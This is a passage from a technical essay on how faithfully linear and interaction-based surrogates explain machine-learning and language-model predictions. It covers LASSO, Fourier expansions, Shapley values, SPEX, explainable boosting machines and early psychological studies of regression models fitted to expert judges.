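The LDS measures only how well the predictions are ranked, so multiplying every weight by 100 or adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change it. The correlations that Shah and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues report don't change either, but they also depend on the relative spacing of the outputs.

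The lender that approves an application only if it contains all three documents shows how much this can hide. Least squares, Shapley values and Occlusion give each document a weight of 1/4, 1/3 and 1. To turn the weights into predictions, Shapley values need a constant of 0 and Occlusion needs −2, so that both match the complete application. Over all eight sets of documents, the scores are:

| Weights | Constant | R² | LDS |
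|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 1/4 each | −1/4 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Shapley, 1/3 each | 0 | −0.90 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion, 1 each | −2 | −7 | 0.61 |

All three methods rank the sets by how many documents they contain, so they get the same LDS. The ranking is enough to choose which sentence to delete first, but predicting whether an answer would stay the same without ten sentences also requires the size of the effects.

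### Why the logit matters

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so effects on them often aren't additive. Suppose the logit of an answer is 6 when two helpful sentences are present, 2 when either one is missing, and −2 when both are missing. The probabilities are then 0.998, 0.881 and 0.119. Deleting one sentence lowers the probability by 0.12, but deleting both lowers it by 0.88. On the logit scale, deleting one sentence lowers the value by 4 and deleting both lowers it by 8, so a weighted sum fits perfectly.

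Ilyas and colleagues used a similar output for images, the logarithm of the ratio between the network's probability for the correct class and its highest probability for a wrong one. They chose not to record only whether the network was right, because that would discard information about confidence and because least squares handles yes/no outputs poorly.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, analysed why this choice might matter so much. In their simplest example, a network classifies a photograph correctly only if its training set contains more than half of a certain group of related images. If there are 11 such images, each included with probability 0.8, a single image rarely changes the result, so a linear surrogate gives it a weight of only 0.026. The surrogate predicts that deleting the whole group will lower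 the probability of a correct answer by 0.23 on average, but the real drop is 0.99.

If the probability instead follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the group grows, its logit is exactly a weighted sum, so the effects of deletions add up. Saunshi and colleagues assumed that curve, so the example explains how the logit could make a network look linear but isn't evidence that real networks follow such curves. The Antarctic example is better evidence, although it comes from only one prompt.

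### Why the LASSO matters

A linear surrogate for 98 sentences has 99 unknowns, one weight per sentence plus an intercept. With only 32 ablations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so least squares can't single one out. The LASSO adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which sets most weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that assumption by counting the sentences whose deletion changed the answer's probability at least twofold, and usually found few, even in long texts.

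The LASSO penalty can matter even with a lot of data. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues got a larger error when they fit the regression to 300,000 networks without the penalty than when they fit it to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen one. If only S of N parts matter, the number of runs the LASSO needs grows roughly with S log N, while ordinary regression may need a number proportional to N.

Saunshi and colleagues worked out what the penalty does to the weights when there are enough ablations. If each part is present half the time and b is a part's least-squares weight, its LASSO weight is

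sign(b) × max(|b| − 2λ, 0)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights smaller than 2λ become zero and the others shrink by 2λ. With λ = 0.05, each of the lender's documents would get 0.15 instead of 0.25. A zero therefore means that the part's average effect was too small to survive the penalty, and the weights that remain are somewhat too small. Fitting ordinary least squares again on the surviving parts would undo the shrinkage.

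### The Fourier expansion

To find out what a linear fit leaves out, we code each part as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. The product of the codes for any group of parts is +1 if an even number of them are absent and −1 if an odd number are, so mathematicians call it a *parity term*. Every function of k removable parts is a weighted sum of the 2ᵏ parity terms, and this sum is its *Fourier expansion*.

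A term's coefficient is the average, over all 2ᵏ ablations, of the output multiplied by the term. For the lender who requires three documents, only the complete application has an output of 1, so every coefficient is 1/8:

f = ⅛(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)

With all three documents, this is 8/8 = 1. If one is missing, four terms are +1 and four are −1, which gives 0.

Under uniform ablation, where a coin flip decides whether each part is present, the parity terms are orthogonal, so the expansion is the functional ANOVA of f for binary inputs. Each term except the constant contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. Because any function of a single binary input is linear, a linear fit misses only the interactions between parts.

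Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear fit keeps the constant and the single-part terms unchanged and drops the others, so its mean squared error is the sum of the dropped terms' squared coefficients. If parts are coded 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, each part's weight is twice the coefficient of its single-part term. The lender's function has seven terms besides the constant, each with a variance of 1/64. The linear fit keeps three of them, so its R² is 3/7, or about 0.43.

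If the lender requires k documents, there are 2ᵏ − 1 equal terms and the fit keeps k, so

R² = k/(2ᵏ − 1).

Suppose the output is 1 when all k parts are present and 0 otherwise, and each part is independently kept or removed with equal probability. The best linear fit then explains a fraction k/(2^k − 1) of the variance in the output, which is 0.67 for k = 2, 0.16 for k = 5, and 0.01 for k = 10. A linear fit therefore can't predict the output well when it depends on many parts all being present together, although the fit's weights are still the correct average effects.

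### Why the single-part terms are often large

A network could, mathematically, have no single-part terms at all. For example, a rule that flags a payment when exactly one of two warning signs is present is a pure parity term, and a linear fit to it has an R² of 0. Linear fits work only because trained networks seldom behave like this rule.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this for a model that judges film reviews and another that matches images to captions. They listed the groups of parts with the largest Fourier coefficients in each function, then checked the smaller groups formed by leaving one part out of each. On average, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also on the list. Networks' interactions therefore tend to resemble the lender's, where the three-way term comes with terms for its pairs and single parts. A linear fit to such a function misses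 the interaction but usually captures some of the effect of the parts involved.

The share of parts that an experimenter removes also matters. If each of three required documents is present with probability p, the linear fit has

R² = 3p²(1 − p)/(1 − p³).

For a lender who accepts any one of the three, swapping p and 1 − p gives the R².

| Share of parts kept | All three required | Any one is enough |
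|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.01 |

When each ablation removes only a small fraction of the parts, it seldom removes two required parts together, so their interaction rarely affects the output. This may have helped Shah and colleagues, who zeroed only 5% or 10% of the components. But removing so few makes the fit worse when parts are substitutes, because the output changes only in the rare case where all of them are removed. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that datamodels fitted on subsets of different sizes were good at predicting different kinds of removal.

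Saunshi and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Two training sets that share most of their images ought to produce networks with similar outputs, a property called *noise stability*. Suppose someone draws a random training set, then redraws each image's inclusion with probability 1 − ρ. The contribution of a parity term with s parts to the average product of the two outputs shrinks by a factor of ρˢ, so large groups lose the most. If the outputs stay similar, large groups can't have contributed much. The resulting bound is

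interactions' share ≤ (1 − h)/(1 − ρ²)

where h is the average product of the two outputs divided by the average squared output.

The bound explains less than it appears to, because the average squared output includes the square of the mean. An almost constant function passes the test easily, even if all its variation comes from interactions. If we subtract the mean first, h cannot exceed ρ, and the bound cannot fall below 1/(1 + ρ), which is more than a half, so the theorem can never guarantee an R² above 0.5.

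The same problem affects their experiment on 1,000 test images. They estimated that interactions made up less than 10% of the average squared output for almost half of the images, and that the linear fit was worst where networks were undecided. If an image's output has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, half of it due to interactions, the interactions' share of the average squared output is 0.5/26, or 2%. If the mean is 0 instead, the share is 50%, although R² is 0.5 in both cases. The mean is near zero for images on which networks are undecided, so the apparently poor fit there may come from measuring it this way.

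Their estimation method is still useful because it lets an analyst estimate the R² of the best linear fit without finding the weights, and the number of networks to train doesn't depend on the size of the training set. The analyst measures the average product at several values of ρ and fits a polynomial, whose coefficients are the contributions of the constant, the single parts, the pairs and so on.

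### Why SHAP can have a negative R²

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, tested how well several kinds of weights predict a language model's output when a coin flip decides whether to mask each word. For a model that judges film reviews, the average R² was:

| Words in the review | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

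They estimated the SHAP weights with KernelSHAP. Across their three data sets, SHAP had a negative R² in 11 of 17 groups of texts. The R² was positive for short reviews and some of the question-answering texts, so Butler and colleagues' later summary that SHAP had an R² below 0 is too sweeping.

Kang and colleagues derive a formula that shows how Shapley values differ from regression weights. With present parts coded as +1, a part's Shapley value is twice the sum of F(S)/|S| over every odd-sized group S that contains the part, where F(S) is the group's Fourier coefficient. For one of the lender's documents, that is 2 × (1/8 + 1/24) = 1/3. The regression weight leaves out the 1/24, so it is 2 × 1/8 = 1/4. Shapley values therefore include a share of some interactions, which helps them add up to the full output but makes them worse at predicting random ablations.

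The constant causes even more of the error. Because Shapley values match the output for the complete input and the empty one, their average prediction under uniform ablation is halfway between those two outputs, regardless of the model's outputs for partial inputs. For the lender, the average prediction is 1/2, but the average output is 1/8. Keeping the Shapley weights but refitting the constant would raise R² from −0.90 to 0.38, close to the best possible 0.43.

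This gets worse as the number of required documents grows. The Shapley predictions have an R² of −7.9 with five required documents and about −280 with ten. When so many are required, the output is 0 for almost every set of documents, so its variance is tiny compared with the errors.

Something similar probably happens with long reviews. If a coin flip decides whether to mask each word of a 1,000-word review, about 95% of the masked copies keep between 469 and 531 words. The model's outputs for such similar copies may vary little and may all be far from the midpoint between its outputs for the full review and a blank one. Sampling error in KernelSHAP may also contribute to the −17.31, so that number doesn't measure the Shapley values alone.

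These results don't count against Shapley values as a way to divide credit. The test uses exactly the ablations for which least squares minimises the error, so regression weights were certain to predict better given enough data. But adding up Shapley values is a poor way to predict what a model would do with half its input missing.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The R² values for ordinary linear fits in SPEX are lower than the early correlations might suggest. On two question-answering tasks with a language model of three billion parameters, LIME reached between 0.29 and 0.53. More ablations are unlikely to close the gap. Butler and colleagues fitted the LASSO to increasing numbers of masked copies, from 4,096 to 16,384 for a text of 256 words, and its R² levelled off, while surrogates with interactions continued to improve. (How much interactions add, and what they cost in clarity,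 is a separate matter.)

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry, presents a method that avoids running new ablations for every prompt. It uses the language model's *attention weights*, which control how strongly each earlier word feeds into the next one. ContextCite's evaluation had included a simple average of these weights for comparison. The new method instead learns from ablation results how much to count each of the model's attention heads, the units that compute the weights. Once trained, it scores the parts of a new prompt from the attention weights alone. The paper reports that it does about as well as methods that run many ablations.

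Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogates come with no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when pieces of the prompt interact. They estimate what would happen if each word or word fragment were the only one missing, without deleting them all in turn:

1. Replace the on/off switch for each piece with a dial, by masking the model's attention to it gradually.
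2. Write the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt, a sum of terms for the slope, the curvature and so on.
3. Compute the slopes for all the pieces in one backward pass through the network, and estimate the higher terms from derivatives in random directions.
4. For the few pieces with the most uncertain estimates, delete the piece and run the model again.

The number of runs grows with √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

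The guarantee holds only if the terms of the series shrink fast enough, and the paper notes that some ways of building the dial would violate this condition. It reports shrinkage consistent with the condition in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and tests the method on a small retrieval task. The method also needs the network's derivatives, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts can't use it.

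Sketching and ContextCite measure different things, so sketching doesn't replace the linear fit. Like Occlusion, an accurate sketch may give a weight near zero to each of two sentences that contain the same fact. ContextCite would give both a positive weight if it had enough ablations, because some of them remove both sentences. Single-deletion effects, even when exact, often predict the effects of larger removals poorly. For the lender's three documents, the single-deletion effects are the Occlusion weights, which have an R² of −7.

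## How much clarity does a more faithful surrogate cost?

An analyst can usually make a surrogate more faithful by replacing straight lines with curves or adding interactions between inputs, but each addition gives the reader more to understand. For ordinary tabular data, the loss of clarity is modest, because a curve for each input and a few pairwise interactions often reproduce most of what a trained model does. For language models, the most faithful surrogates contain hundreds of interaction terms, which suit software better than human readers. The loss of clarity is hard to quantify more exactly because the usual complexity measures count terms rather than how much people understand.

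### Misfit plus a penalty

The trade-off is often written as an optimisation. The analyst picks the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the misfit between g and the model f over a neighbourhood π, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. *An interpretable stacking ensemble learning framework based on multi-dimensional data*, a study that predicts patients' levels of the drug olanzapine, gives this as LIME's objective. Ω might be the number of non-zero weights, the depth of a decision tree or the LASSO's penalty.

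For the lender's table, let the misfit be 1 − R², and charge a price λ for every slope that the reader has to remember. Four surrogates then compete:

| Surrogate | Slopes | 1 − R² | Wins when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | above 0.92 |
| Straight line | 1 | 0.080 | 0.074 to 0.92 |
| Line with a bend at two missed payments | 2 | 0.007 | 0.003 to 0.074 |
| Separate step for each missed payment | 4 | 0 | below 0.003 |

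The line with a bend adds 1.9 points for each of the first two missed payments and 6.1 for each later one. The bend seems worth adding, but that depends on λ, which the data don't determine. It is also debatable whether the position of the bend counts as one more thing to remember. If it does, the straight line does better when λ is 0.037 or higher.

Analysts often choose the penalty λ by cross-validation, fitting the surrogate on part of the data and testing it on the rest. This guards against overfitting by selecting the penalty whose surrogate predicts best on new inputs, but it doesn't account for the reader's needs.

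Counting terms has a deeper problem, because the count depends on which building blocks the analyst uses. Three of the earlier rules can each be written with "and" terms, which equal 1 when every part in a group is present, or with the parity terms of the Fourier expansion. Leaving out the constant, they need:

| Rule | "And" terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|
| All three documents required | 1 | 7 |
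| Any one of three documents is enough | 7 | 7 |
| Exactly one of two warning signs | 3 | 1 |

In English, each rule takes one short sentence.

So Ω measures the length of a description in a chosen language, not whether that language suits people. According to the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, AI research has no formal definition of interpretability that could settle whether it does. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) builds models from main effects and interactions mainly because users are familiar with them. That is sensible, but users' familiarity with these terms isn't evidence of understanding.

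Some methods cap the surrogate's complexity instead of penalising it. The software described in *midr* (2025) allows interactions of up to m inputs and minimises the share of the model's variation that the surrogate leaves unexplained. The analyst no longer has to decide how heavily to penalise an interaction between two inputs relative to a curve in one input, but still has to choose m.

### Curves and selected pairs

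A GAM replaces each straight line with a curve. To predict an output by hand, a reader finds the height of each input's curve and adds the heights, which is no harder than the multiplying and adding in a linear regression. But a single number no longer summarises each input, so the reader has to look at a plot instead.

The next step is to add pairwise interactions, each of which the reader can see as a heat map. A model with 81 inputs has 3,240 pairs, so nobody would look at all of them. In 2013 Lou, Caruana and colleagues proposed the GA2M, a GAM with a small number of selected pairs. The best-known version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which builds its curves from small decision trees:

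1. Take one input, fit a small tree that uses only that input to the current errors, and add a fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. Move to the next input, and cycle through them all many times.
2. Freeze the curves, and rank the pairs by how much a crude two-input model of each would reduce the remaining errors.
3. Fit the best few pairs in the same way, with trees that use both inputs.

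An explainable boosting machine (EBM) trained on a black-box model's outputs is a surrogate for that model. Each of its trees uses only one input or one pair of inputs, so thousands of trees can be added together into one plot per input or pair. The curves have steps because a tree's output is flat between its splits.

Ferrere and colleagues trained EBMs on real outcomes, alongside the neural networks and XGBoost models that they decomposed. On three data sets they also trained neural additive models, which have curves but no pairs. The scores measure accuracy, so they show what the restrictions cost when the readable model does the predicting itself:

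| Data set | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | – |
| Californian house prices | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Census income | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Electrical grid | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Superconductors | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |

The EBM scored within 0.04 of the best opaque model every time. It scored higher on the diabetes data, but that may be luck, since the data cover only 768 patients. The neural additive models scored 0.03 to 0.07 below the EBMs, which suggests that pairwise terms are worth including, although some of the gap may come from using networks instead of trees.

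### How much each level adds

Before adding pairwise interactions to a surrogate, an analyst would like to know how much of the model's variance they account for. This is difficult when inputs are correlated, because the variances of the separate components no longer add up to the total. Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid (2024), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, avoid the problem by treating all effects of the same order as one block. They require the sum of the effects in each block to be uncorrelated with the sum of all lower-order effects, which they call *stacked orthogonality*. For example, the sum of all pairwise interactions must be uncorrelated with the sum of all main effects.

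The variance then splits by level. I₁ is the share due to main effects, I₂ is the share due to pairwise interactions, and all the shares add up to 1. In the earlier example of f = x₁ + x₂ with correlated inputs, 1.2 of the total variance of 3.2 belonged to neither input. Stacked orthogonality puts both main effects in one block, so I₁ is 1.

The method has three steps:

1. Draw a sample of inputs and record the model's outputs.
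2. Fit a surrogate that has a small neural network for every input and every group of inputs, until it matches the outputs almost perfectly. Overfitting is not a concern, since the aim is to reproduce the outputs exactly.
3. Start with the highest-order interaction. Use regression to find the part of it that lower-order effects could express, move that part down to them, and keep the remainder. Do the same at each level below.

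Step 3 puts everything that a sum of curves can reproduce into the main effects, so I₁ is the R² of the best GAM surrogate, and I₁ + I₂ is the R² after adding a term for every pair of features.

Köhler and colleagues tried the method on three artificial models with ten correlated inputs. With 5,000 rows of data, the main effects accounted for 50%, 92% and 98% of the variance, and the effects of pairs of inputs for 47.5%, 8% and 2%. Pairs therefore matter a lot in the first model but add little in the third. The estimates need plenty of data. With 2,000 rows, the pairs' share in the first model came out at 41% instead of 47.5%.

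The published version, by Köhler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), adds a real case, a random forest that predicts the ecological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay from land use, climate and watershed features. In a lecture with the same title, Schmid (2026) gives an I₁ of 0.908 for this forest, which means that one curve per input accounts for 91% of the variance in its predictions.

Fitting a network to every group soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Users with many inputs can specify the effects they care about and combine the rest into one large interaction.

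Schmid calls I₁ + I₂ the model's "degree of interpretability", but the sum is a good measure only of how much of the model curves and heat maps can reproduce, not of whether anyone can understand them. Suppose a lender approves an application only if it includes all ten required documents, and each document has an independent 50% chance of being included. Main effects and pairs then account for 55 of 1,023 equal shares of the variance, so the degree of interpretability is 5%, even though anyone can understand the rule. A model that needs all 3,240 pairs of 81 inputs could score 100%, even though that many heat maps would be hard to take in.

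### Local surrogates that bend

The same choice arises when explaining single predictions. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace LIME's linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS adds up *hinge functions*, which are zero on one side of a point and rise in a straight line on the other, and it can multiply hinges to represent interactions. Their method, HF-LIME, also draws the altered copies from a ball around the case instead of weighting them by closeness. This sampling comes from LEMON, an older method with a linear surrogate.

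Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five data sets, with three kinds of model and six neighbourhood widths. HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's, and LEMON's was 47% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, which doesn't make the explanation harder to understand. The bends removed 32% of the error remaining with LEMON.

LIME's results are also suspiciously bad. Its root mean squared error reached 0.85 for one model of the wine data. The model's output is a probability, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. A line that does worse than a constant can't be a good linear fit to the test points, so LEMON is the fairer comparison.

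How much HF-LIME's bends improve on LEMON's straight line depends on the model, the data and the width of the neighbourhood. For a neural network trained on the diabetes data, HF-LIME cut the error from 0.015 to 0.001 in the narrowest neighbourhood, where the line was already accurate to within two percentage points, but only from 0.192 to 0.185 in the widest. The bends helped more with a random forest trained on the wine data, where the error fell from 0.124 to 0.065 at LIME's default width.

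Shrestha and colleagues state that MARS is about as interpretable as linear regression, but they don't test this. HF-LIME also uses the hinges' coefficients to combine them into one contribution per feature. In the lender's surrogate with one bend, the coefficients are 6.14 for each payment above two and −1.86 for each payment short of two. Their sum is 4.29, which isn't the slope on either side of the bend. A reader who sees only this total gets the simplicity of a linear surrogate but loses the extra fidelity.

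### Interactions among hundreds of words

Selecting from all the pairs works for tables but not for long texts. A review of 256 words has 32,640 pairs and 2.8 million triples, and a surrogate can't estimate a separate weight for each. SPEX uses a sparse Fourier transform to search for the few large interactions without listing every group of words. Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the language model for a text with 100 parts.

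Their own algorithm, ProxySPEX, matches SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth as many runs. It exploits the tendency of large interactions to come with large effects for smaller groups of the same words:

1. **Mask and query.** Mask random sets of words and record the model's output for each masked copy.
2. **Fit trees.** Train gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the output from which words remain. A tree splits on one word at a time, so it finds an interaction easily when some of the words also matter individually.
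3. **Extract the interactions.** Convert the trees into a Fourier expansion and keep only the largest coefficients.
4. **Refit.** If it improves the predictions, estimate those coefficients again by regression.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and works from the leaves upwards. The expansion at each split is half the sum of the two branches' expansions, plus half their difference multiplied by the +1 or −1 code of the word at that split. In a tree for the lender who requires three documents, the last split, on x₃, leads to 0 or 1, which gives ½ + ½x₃. The split above has this expression on one branch and 0 on the other, which gives ¼(1 + x₂ + x₃ + x₂x₃). The top split gives the eight terms found earlier, each with coefficient ⅛.

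Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering tasks, and images with captions. On average it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO, and its advantage grew as they used more masked copies. If those are relative gains, a linear R² of 0.60 would become roughly 0.69 to 0.75. SPEX can go higher with enough runs. To study the structure of interactions, the researchers ran SPEX on 20 reviews and 20 captioned images until its R² passed 0.9.

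ProxySPEX has a weakness that follows from its design. In simulations where large interactions came without effects from smaller groups, the trees did poorly.

On the film reviews and the captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough to keep essentially all of the fidelity. A linear surrogate for one of these reviews would have 256 to 512 weights, one for each word. But the 200 coefficients are harder to use, because a parity term changes sign whenever someone masks one of its words. To predict the output for a masked copy, a reader would have to work out the signs of 200 groups of words. Converting the parity terms into "and" terms makes each one easier to read but may increase their number.

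Interactions also make it harder to find the ten words whose removal would lower the output most. With a linear surrogate, the reader picks the words with the ten largest weights. With interactions, the effect of removing one word depends on which others are removed, so ProxySPEX uses an optimisation program to choose the ten. On all four tasks, removing these words changed the output more than removing those chosen using LASSO.

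Butler and colleagues used the same approach to shrink a language model. They took three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 96 attention heads in total, and switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times while the model answered history questions. They then used each surrogate to decide which heads to keep. The model scored higher on new questions with the heads chosen using ProxySPEX than with those chosen using the LASSO. Nobody had to read the surrogate to choose the heads, so its complexity was not a drawback.

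People can still read the largest interactions one at a time. In data from Ilyas and colleagues' 300,000 networks, ProxySPEX found pairs of nearly identical training photographs whose joint influence was smaller than the sum of their separate influences. Such an interaction is easy to understand, and no linear surrogate could express it. Butler and colleagues nonetheless list readability among ProxySPEX's limitations, because interactions are harder to understand than separate weights.

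### What people understand

Since no formula for Ω settles what people understand, researchers have to test people. A reader who studies a surrogate g and then guesses the model's output makes an error with two parts:

f − r = (f − g) + (g − r)

where r is the reader's guess. The gap f − g is what fidelity measures. The gap g − r is what a penalty ought to measure, and an experiment can. A more faithful surrogate helps the reader only if it narrows the first gap by more than it widens the other.

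Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well people could follow a linear model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Laypeople saw descriptions of apartments and a model's predictions of their prices. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. The researchers compared three things:

- how closely participants could guess the model's prediction
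- how far their own estimate of the price departed from that prediction
- whether they corrected the model on unusual apartments, where it was badly wrong.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely. People who could see the weights were also less likely to notice and correct the model's large errors than people who saw only a black box. The researchers suspect that information overload caused this.

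The versions made practically the same predictions, so the differences in people's performance came from what they saw. Fewer inputs and visible weights made the model easier to simulate, which gives some support to penalties that count terms. They didn't make people better at catching mistakes, which an auditor needs to do more than simulate the model. However, the participants weren't experts and had a single number to judge. A lending officer with time to study the weights might do better.

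In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal measured f − r directly by asking people to predict a classifier's output before and after seeing explanations of it. LIME's linear weights improved people's predictions for tabular data. The researchers didn't find that people's ratings of an explanation reflected how much it had helped them, so asking users whether a surrogate is clear is a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

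Neither experiment gave people a line, a set of curves and a list of interactions for the same model, so we know how much fidelity each step adds but not how much it reduces people's understanding.

### Explain the model or replace it?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She points out that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right about 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know which. She also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful columns of data. For example, a list of three if-then rules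 using age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

Her argument is strong against global surrogates. If y is the real outcome, the surrogate's error is

y − g = (y − f) + (f − g)

so a surrogate that matches the model closely is nearly as accurate as the model and could replace it. If it doesn't match closely, people shouldn't rely on it as a description. The EBM scores above also support her, since the readable models gave up at most 0.04. Doctors have a practical reason to agree. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, an article by infectious-disease specialists, prefers the simpler model whenever accuracy is equal, and notes that an implausible coefficient can alert clinicians to errors in the data.

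One objection to Rudin's advice is that readable models do sometimes lose accuracy. For the electrical grid, 0.04 of accuracy may matter more than a set of plots. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) observes that an opaque model may predict well because it doesn't have to be a sum of simple parts, and that the same freedom makes it hard to explain faithfully. The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify using surrogates, because they fit worst in these cases.

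Another reply is that models called interpretable may not be easy to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues measured how well people understood models for two public-policy problems. They didn't find that readable models were easier to understand than black boxes with explanations. One reason they suggest is that more information about a model can confuse people, which fits the apartment experiment. This weakens the claim that readable models help their users, but it doesn't affect Rudin's point about fidelity, since an expert who checks a readable model is checking the model itself.

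Practitioners have generally not followed Rudin's advice. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* reviewed 98 models and found that 62 were black boxes. Of the 47 black boxes with a stated method of explanation, 27 used SHAP. These models predict infections from patient records, and Rudin expects readable models to perform as well as black boxes on this kind of problem.

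Her advice doesn't help an auditor, who has to describe the model a company already uses. It also doesn't help much with general language models. Nobody knows how to write a GAM that can answer arbitrary questions, and a word has no fixed curve because its effect depends on the words around it. For these models, a surrogate of one answer may be the most readable description available, even with an R² of 0.6. The advice does apply to language models used for narrow tasks. A lender who uses one to score applications from twenty fields could train an EBM on the same fields and compare the two on real repayments before deciding whether the opaque model is worth explaining.

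## Does a close fit show how a decision was made?

A weighted sum can closely fit a set of decisions even if the decision-maker didn't compute one, because very different procedures can give nearly the same answers on the same cases. Psychologists studying human experts worked on this problem decades before anyone fitted a surrogate to a neural network.

### Regressions fitted to people

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using linear models to study how corn judges made their decisions. By the 1950s psychologists were doing the same with clinicians. They gave a clinician many patients' test scores, asked for a rating of each patient, and regressed the ratings on the scores.

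Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called such a regression *paramorphic*, a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Similarly, a regression can describe a clinician's ratings correctly without showing how the clinician arrived at them.

His example has two pieces of information, X and Y, and two rules for the judgement J:

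- J = X + Y
- J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the rules agree whenever X + Y isn't negative. Someone who follows the root formula takes different steps from someone who adds, but with ordinary test scores you couldn't tell them apart by their ratings, however many you collected. If X + Y can be negative, a single case can distinguish them. For example, when X = −3 and Y = 1, adding gives −2 and the root formula gives 2.

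An auditor may not care about the steps the lender's model takes to reach a decision. If a surrogate matched that model on every possible application, including edited ones, the auditor could use it to find out what the model would output for any of them. But a high R² on a sample of real applications is much weaker evidence than that.

Hoffman illustrated the method with a few judges, two of whom rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The linear model's predictions correlated at 0.948 with the ratings of "Judge 15" and at 0.829 with those of "Judge 18". Because people are inconsistent, he also asked both judges to rate the same people again some days later. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.876 for Judge 15 and 0.836 for Judge 18. Dividing each model's correlation by the square root of this figure estimates how well the model fits the repeatable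 part of the judge's ratings. The result is 0.91 for Judge 18 and 1.01 for Judge 15, which means there was nothing systematic left to explain in Judge 15's ratings.

He then asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information by how much each had mattered to them. Judge 18's points agreed well with the regression. Judge 15's differed clearly on three of the nine, although the linear model fitted this judge almost perfectly. The close fit doesn't show whether Judge 15 was wrong about their own reasoning or the regression divided the credit among correlated inputs differently from the judge.

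Another case seems to favour the regression. A counselling psychologist, "D", rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for overall patterns, paid attention mainly to extreme scores, and considered some scores in pairs. Hoffman reports a model based on this description, with products for the pairs and a transformation that gave less weight to scores near the average. It correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, while a plain linear model reached 0.91, and Hoffman remarked that people may like to think they are more complex than they are.

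That conclusion is premature by Hoffman's own argument. The complicated model was only one way to model what D said, and perhaps a poor one. For example, D said that two of the scores raise his rating when both are very low and lower it when both are very high. A sum of the two scores captures this at least as well as their product does.

Hoffman also tried to make the weights more trustworthy. His *relative weight* for an input is its standardised regression weight times its correlation with the judgements, divided by R². Relative weights add up to 1, and he argued that the relative weight is zero for any input the judge ignored. This is true if the judge's rule is linear, but not for the earlier model that computes x₁² and doesn't use x₂. In that case, the standardised weight and correlation for x₂ are both 0.71 and R² is 0.5, so the relative weight of x₂ is 0.71²/0.5 ≈ 1.

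### Models that beat their judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a linear model of an expert could make better decisions than the expert. He used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored on 11 scales. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to use only those 11 scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scales, so a weighted sum of the scores ought to do badly.

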